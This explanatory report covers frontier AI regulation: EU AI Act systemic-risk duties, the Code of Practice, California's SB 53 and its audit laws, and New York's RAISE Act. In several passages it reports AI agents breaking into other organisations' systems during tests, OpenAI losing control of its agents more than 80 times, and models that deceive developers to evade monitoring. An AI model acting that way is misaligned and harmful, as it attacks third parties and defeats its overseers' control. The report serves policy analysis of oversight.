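The Commission adopted a standard form for the summary in July 2025. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data-protection authority, explains that the summary lists the main collections of data used to train a model. A photographer could learn from it that a provider used a large public set of images, but probably not whether her own pictures were among them. Many providers have published only cursory information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

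Providers of open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The news site Arab48 notes that this exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main risks as incidents involving dangerous chemicals, germs or radioactive material, AI systems that escape human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and harm to fundamental rights. China's national standard for chatbots has no test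 questions on weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text of the Act as amended in 2026, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the extra duties stay in place.

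The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody has notified it or if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets. The notifications and the list amount to a small model registry, although the Act doesn't use that name. Because a provider often knows a model's size before training begins, the duty to notify can start earlier than China's filings, which are tied to offering a service to the public.

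### The Code of Practice and the companies that refused it

The Act states the extra duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns them into specific steps. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic-risk models.

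Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not immunity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He expected it to hold back advanced AI in Europe. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

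Kaplan had a point about the level of detail, since the Act doesn't mention reports every six months or a framework due two weeks before release. The safety chapter also demands much more than companies were doing before, which CSET considers a strength. But a provider that rejects the Code still has to assess and reduce the same risks, and must persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate. Refusing to sign could therefore mean more paperwork for Meta, depending on how many questions the AI Office asks.

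The compliance burden is heaviest for small providers because they have fewer staff. The Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting. Signatories can also reuse earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate.

### What a Model Report contains

The safety chapter requires a safety framework, which covers all of a company's models, and a Model Report for each model with systemic risk.

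The framework must state what level of risk the company accepts and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. For risks divided into tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now. It must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The forecasts could be among the framework's most useful parts, since model cards describe only existing models. They can be vague, though, because the Code accepts ranges and probabilities.

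For a Model Report, the company must provide:

- a description of the model, including how the company trained it, how it behaves and how people are likely to use it
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the results of its risk assessment, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
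- the safeguards against misuse, loss of control and theft
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- any significant changes that the model makes to the wider risks from AI.

The samples let an official check what produced a score. Suppose Marlow reports that a model failed 98 percent of its hacking tasks. If the samples show that the model stopped because a tool in the test environment had crashed, the score is weak evidence of its abilities. Five samples could easily miss such a fault if it affected only some of the tasks, but the AI Office can ask for more.

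The main weakness is that the company runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code normally also requires independent outside evaluators, but a company can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched and found nobody qualified. Even a complete Model Report therefore depends on the assumptions Barnett and Thiergart describe, for example that the testers drew out everything the model can do. The report at least puts the company's reasoning in writing, so officials can question it.

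The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office doesn't approve the model, so its officials might start reading the report on the day the public starts using the model. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for releasing the model and any changes to the wider risks.

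The company must update the report if an incident, a large gain in the model's ability or another development seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the cause is a change the company plans to make, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

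The public sees much less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive security and commercial information. The secrecy is useful because a company would be reluctant to describe the weak points of its safeguards in a document that attackers could read. But if the AI Office doesn't notice that a report is poor, outside researchers are unlikely to notice either.

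### From a training plan to six months after release

Suppose that Marlow has signed the Code and is planning Wren, its first model for the EU market. Wren will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. Marlow has 10,000 of the H100 chips from the earlier example, running at half their peak speed:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP per day

Training therefore takes about 70 days, and Wren passes 10^25 FLOP on the 24th day. The two-week period starts before then, because Marlow knows from its own plan that Wren will pass the threshold.

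| Date | What happens | What the AI Office has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Marlow approves the training plan | Nothing yet |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission | Notice that Wren will exceed 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 March | Training starts | No change |
| 15 March | Last day to confirm the safety framework, four weeks after the notice | Framework by 22 March |
| 24 March | Wren passes 10^25 FLOP | No change |
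| 10 May | Training ends | No change |
| 1 September | Marlow releases Wren | Model Report |
| 1 March 2028 | Six months after release | Updated Model Report |

The AI Office would know about Wren more than six months before the public. During training, it would also learn how Marlow plans to manage severe risks, but it would have no test results until September unless it asked for them. Marlow must run quick evaluations at set points during development, perhaps after every 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't have to send each result to the AI Office.

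In December 2027 Marlow decides to let Wren browse the web and run code. If this could seriously undermine its reasons for considering Wren safe, Marlow must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before it switches the tools on. Marlow must give the AI Office the update within five business days of confirming it.

On 10 February 2028, Marlow discovers that someone has stolen Wren's weights. The Act sets no fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the Code does. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. So Marlow would have until 15 February to send its first report.

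By March 2028 the AI Office has a notification, a framework, a Model Report with updates and an incident report. The public has the training summary, Wren's name on the Commission's list and whatever Marlow has published about its safety work. If Marlow had trained Wren with less than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Office would normally have only the training summary unless it asked for more.

### Powers to inspect, restrict and fine

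Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself, fine providers and order them to reduce risks. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can also, in extreme cases, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million would risk up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover.

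The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model demand access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the provider's own employees have and possibly beyond it. Officials can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what they do, which would stop Marlow from learning the AI Office's test questions and training its next model to pass them.

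The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but may narrow the choice of experts considerably, because the few organisations that can test frontier models often work with the companies that build them.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also see the evidence, though some confidential documents go only to its outside lawyers and experts. If the Commission finds initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings.

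Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor CAISI has comparable powers. But the EU still had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*, an early October AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A fine may do little to help if American law forbids the provider to comply.

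Officials also need to be able to run their own tests under this system, and the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it. Until these are ready, its inspection powers are weaker in practice than in law.

It is also unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, which could leave one or two of these people for each model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people. Yet the AFP report in October put the total at around 125, below the earlier 140, so the counts probably cover different groups.

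Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks.

The AI Office can also get information from a provider's employees and from companies that use its models. It has a confidential whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to report a dangerous test result that Marlow had left out of its Model Report. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its provider has broken the rules. A company that pays for a model and hasn't received the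 documentation it needs is in a much better position to complain than New York's job applicants, who often don't know that software has scored them.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives 29 August.

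The earlier date is almost certainly right. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests the same day (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

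The requests covered two subjects. One was safety and security, which the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. She said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

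The questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq give this figure for the copyright requests alone, while AFP and Borak give it for all companies questioned on any subject. Some companies may have received questions on other subjects too, since Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

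The Commission did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

### Simple requests and requests by decision

The letters were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains the term for AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete reply.

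Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model "shall supply" the information the European Commission requests. The article doesn't mention simple requests. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Sources disagree about whether a provider can be fined for ignoring the first letter. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send another request, and the provider risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Mondaq and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, treat a refusal to answer as enough for a fine. The wording of Article 91 supports the stricter view. The Commission may still prefer to begin with a simple request, because it takes little effort and most companies will probably answer rather than test whether they can be fined.

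### Replies and results up to December 2026

The companies replied, at least in part. On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and added that the requests did not in themselves prove a breach or amount to a penalty. A few days earlier, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the rules were working because they had forced providers to give regulators information, but he declined to give details.

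The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named both companies on 14 October, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen during testing.

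These may be the August requests rather than new ones, since Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. If so, the August letters had a specific purpose for at least two companies. The summary doesn't make clear which documents the AI Office found insufficient. If they included Model Reports, the Code's main reporting tool had not given the AI Office the information it needed about the year's most serious incidents.

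Public reports up to early December don't mention any finding, order or fine arising from the requests. Three months is a short time for an investigation, so this doesn't mean the Commission has lost interest or was satisfied with the replies. Mätzler still thought in December that the requests had sharpened what the AI Office expects of providers.

Outsiders cannot check Regnier's claim about safety and security because the questions and answers are confidential. They can partly check the claim about training data, because the Act requires providers to publish summaries of their training data. Researchers could count how many summaries were online before 24 August and how many have appeared since. A clear increase would be good evidence that formal requests achieved something that the AI Office's informal questions had not.

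## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to write some of the same documents that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, including a safety framework and a report on each new model. Unlike the Code, which Meta declined to sign, the act is mandatory. But it gives state officials no power to inspect a model or keep it off the market.

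### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

SB 53 is the second attempt at AI safety legislation by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, which would have made companies liable if their models caused serious harm and contained a section on third-party audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, he said the bill overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. The two accounts are compatible, since the companies also argued that the bill went too far.

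Newsom then convened a working group of researchers to propose another approach. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June, based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in practice in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to the act. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims.

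Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53, and in July 2025 he expanded it to follow the report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The bill no longer required audits when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### Two tiers of developer

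SB 53 covers general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Heron, at 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below the threshold. If Marlow used another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, Heron would reach 1.05 × 10^26 and the act would cover it.

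A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company
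- report critical safety incidents
- refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers or breaches of the act.

A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year
- add summaries of its risk assessments and their results to each transparency report, and explain how far outside evaluators took part
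- send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models
- run a channel through which safety staff can raise concerns anonymously.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its security against theft and its use of outside assessors. Most of these concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

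Releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a launch restricted to a few business partners can trigger the transparency report. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as releasing it. Marlow could therefore let a government institute test Heron's successor for months before publishing anything about it.

### Who must report an incident

Law firms have summarised the reporting duty in different ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists incident reporting alongside the safety framework, as if the same companies owed both. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) correctly says that all frontier developers must report incidents, but adds that they all need an internal whistleblower channel, which the statute requires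 only of large developers.

Under the act, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025). Cal OES, which mostly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes, may therefore not be the first to hear about the most urgent incidents.

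Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

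Only the last of these can occur without anyone being harmed. If someone stole the weights of a Marlow model covered by both regimes, Marlow would have five days to tell the EU's AI Office under the Code of Practice, but it would not have to tell California unless the theft hurt someone or led to a catastrophe.

Only large developers face the act's civil penalties. The attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if they fail to publish or send a required document, fail to report an incident, make a false statement or violate their own framework. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must also report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

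These penalties are small for the companies involved. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3 percent of turnover. Unlike California's original labelling law, SB 53 doesn't count each day of a breach as a separate violation.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

| Item | Who provides it | Who receives it | Open to the public |
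|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Anyone, on the company's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours | No |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Cal OES | No |
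| Protected report by safety staff | The employee | The attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority in the company | No, if it goes to the state |
| Annual anonymised reports, from 2027 | Cal OES and the attorney general | The legislature and the governor | The act doesn't say |

Companies can black out passages of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The act doesn't require them to send the full version to anyone, so California's officials may never see passages of a signatory's framework that the EU's AI Office can read.

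The legislature exempted the confidential reports from the state's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. According to CalMatters (2025), even the copies lawmakers receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The legislature justified the secrecy in the act by saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched security flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold a report on an incident that ended a year earlier.

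SB 53 also gives outsiders little information about training data. A separate law, AB 2013, took effect the same day and requires companies to disclose more about the data they use.

### Models still inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, including models they have not released. These summaries are the part of the act most likely to give the state information it could not get elsewhere, because China's filings and the EU's Model Reports are tied to a public launch and the federal reporting duty no longer exists.

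Suppose Marlow had revenue of $800 million in 2026 and starts training Heron's successor, with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, in January 2027. Training ends in March, and Marlow's engineers use the model to write code until its release in October. On a three-month schedule, Marlow would send summaries in June and September. An official would learn before the public that Marlow was using a powerful new model and whether Marlow thought the model might escape the company's monitoring.

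The duty is looser than this example suggests. The default is a summary every three months, but a developer can set "another reasonable schedule" by writing to Cal OES. The act doesn't say what a summary must contain, and it refers to "any assessment", so how much the state receives depends on how often the company carries out assessments. The framework must describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but the company writes the framework itself.

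Cal OES may also do little with the summaries of internal use. The act requires it to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries. The provisions on annual reports and on the power to share reports with the legislature and other agencies don't mention the summaries either.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no paying customers or large affiliate would not have to provide summaries, even if it trained the most capable model in the state. It would have to publish only a basic transparency report when it released the model, and nothing if it never released it.

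### Protection for employees who report

Safety staff can tell officials what a company has left out of its disclosures. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act.

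A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that reporting probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Employees can ask a court to stop the retaliation during the case. Large developers must give anyone who uses the anonymous channel a monthly update on the investigation.

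Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had sought. The definition is narrow and excludes contractors and former employees. At Marlow it would cover a member of the safety team, but probably not an engineer who noticed during training that a model had been reading other teams' files. "Illusion" goes too far, though, because SB 53 explicitly preserves other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law to report violations of the act. The engineer would have that protection if she reported a missing or false document, but her protection would be less certain if she reported a danger that broke no law.

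### The first year

Companies and members of the public file reports through a secure portal run by the state's cybersecurity centre, part of Cal OES. The portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which doesn't give the number of reports received.

The first anonymised reports are due from January 2027. Cal OES will cover the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will cover the reports from safety staff. Few companies train models above 10^26 FLOP, so Cal OES may struggle to give much detail without revealing which company was involved. A report of zero incidents would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies did not report what happened, or that what happened hurt nobody and so did not meet the law's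 definition of an incident.

The biggest developers had published frameworks before the act required them, so the frameworks are a poor measure of what it has changed. The legislature acknowledged these earlier frameworks in the act but complained that developers' reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. The difference since January is that the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework.

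In the state's main court action of the year over frontier models, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over incidents including its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair-competition law also covers business practices that other statutes make unlawful.

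According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than it had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

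No court has tested these allegations yet. But if the figure is right, it came from an investigation. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. By then Hugging Face had made the July attack public, so officials knew what to ask about.

### The Carnegie report and its advice

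Singer and colleagues, who published their guide on 10 November, judge the act as a way of producing evidence. In their view, policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, which can inform later rules. Singer and colleagues write that the act should not be the final US policy on advanced AI.

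On this view, a weak penalty or a missing audit matters less than whether the documents are good enough to learn from. The report therefore concentrates on choices that the statute leaves open or that officials must revisit:

- **Which companies to cover.** From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the definitions apply to it, which is hard with a compute threshold. The department can only recommend, so the legislature would have to change the number.
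- **How detailed frameworks should be.** The act lists ten subjects but sets no level of detail. Marlow could write a vague paragraph on each, and a vague promise is harder to break.
- **How to triage incident information.** Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, so it needs a way to find a serious warning among complaints about chatbots.

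Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They say the state must prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over developing better AI systems.

The report is persuasive about what to do next, but it somewhat overstates the "verify" part of "trust but verify" when it says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. SB 53 itself gives Cal OES reports to read and lets the attorney general sue, but it gives neither of them the right to test a model, visit a laboratory or see a redacted passage. The attorney general can investigate under other laws, but an investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong.

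Carnegie discloses that several contributors changed jobs after completing their work on the report. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Chen's move makes it more likely that the advice will reach the officials who run the portal. The other two moves are a reason to read the advice on coverage and detail with some care, since Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in both, but the moves don't show that anyone slanted the report.

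### Too weak, or usefully narrow

Wiener told a conference in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, describing it as a transparency law that does not impede technological development. Three months earlier, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued the opposite in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Its main objection was that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's statement that the bill "does a little, not enough".

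Winshell makes a related complaint in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill and led to the removal of provisions on safety and liability.

There are better reasons for SB 53's narrow scope than industry convenience. The more ambitious SB 1047 never became law, while SB 53 has imposed duties on the largest developers since January. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and said it might need to legislate for them later. Requiring companies to publish their own methods may also reveal more useful differences between them than a standard form would.

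Events in 2026 have supported the critics on verification. The attorney general opened his investigation after public reports of an attack, much as ARI had predicted. These events have not shown that a broader law would have prevented the attack, and the public does not know what Cal OES learned from the confidential summaries. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge. He also predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, but they began to return before then.

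### Auditors, but no compulsory audit

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI systems. Neither law requires a company to have an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two tiers of auditor.

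The lower tier is compulsory for auditors. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 nobody in California may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list their qualifications and the laws they audit against, and keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not audit their own earlier work, or take a job where a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. If a member of Marlow's safety team joined an audit firm, the firm could not assign her to audit her former responsibilities at Marlow until 12 months had passed.

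SB 813 creates the upper, voluntary tier. The state will certify "independent verification organisations" with the expertise to assess models for safety risks. Mondaq notes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives companies some reason to hire an auditor. But a company that expects a bad result can choose not to commission an audit, much as some New York employers declined to post their hiring audits.

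Newsom sped up the work nine days later. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) tells the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete the preparatory work for the register by 1 December 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four changes to state law:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers
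- having them check companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases in which a company loses control of a model.

The order could only ask for advice on these points, because making them compulsory requires a new statute. The governor appointed four experts to help, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute.

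Their advice went further than the order. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they proposed mandatory independent testing, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. The state would also license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. A staff member at the evaluator METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. Having the state assign auditors would remove some of that pressure, unlike a registration number.

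Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), a reprint of the governor's announcement, describes an additional power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Under the shutdown proposal, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could immediately halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. Verification organisations would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, so the state would no longer depend on the company's summary.

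None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but any that pass will almost certainly go to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, rather than Newsom.

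## New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of California's SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. New York adds a register of large developers, a much shorter deadline for incident reports and a levy to pay for supervision, while Illinois adds a yearly independent audit.

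### New York's register of developers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned its thresholds and some key definitions with California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company is headquartered.

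Companies send their filings to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California gave the job to its disaster agency. DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register there by 1 January (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). They must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years, or when the company changes ownership (Infobae, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*, 2026).

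Large developers share the cost of the office, DIGIT, through a levy. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* points out that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the New York bill included one. The levy could spare DIGIT the funding shortage that New York City's consumer department blamed for its weak enforcement of hiring audits. But DIGIT is still small. In September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, and said more would join within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from elsewhere in its parent department were already working on the act.

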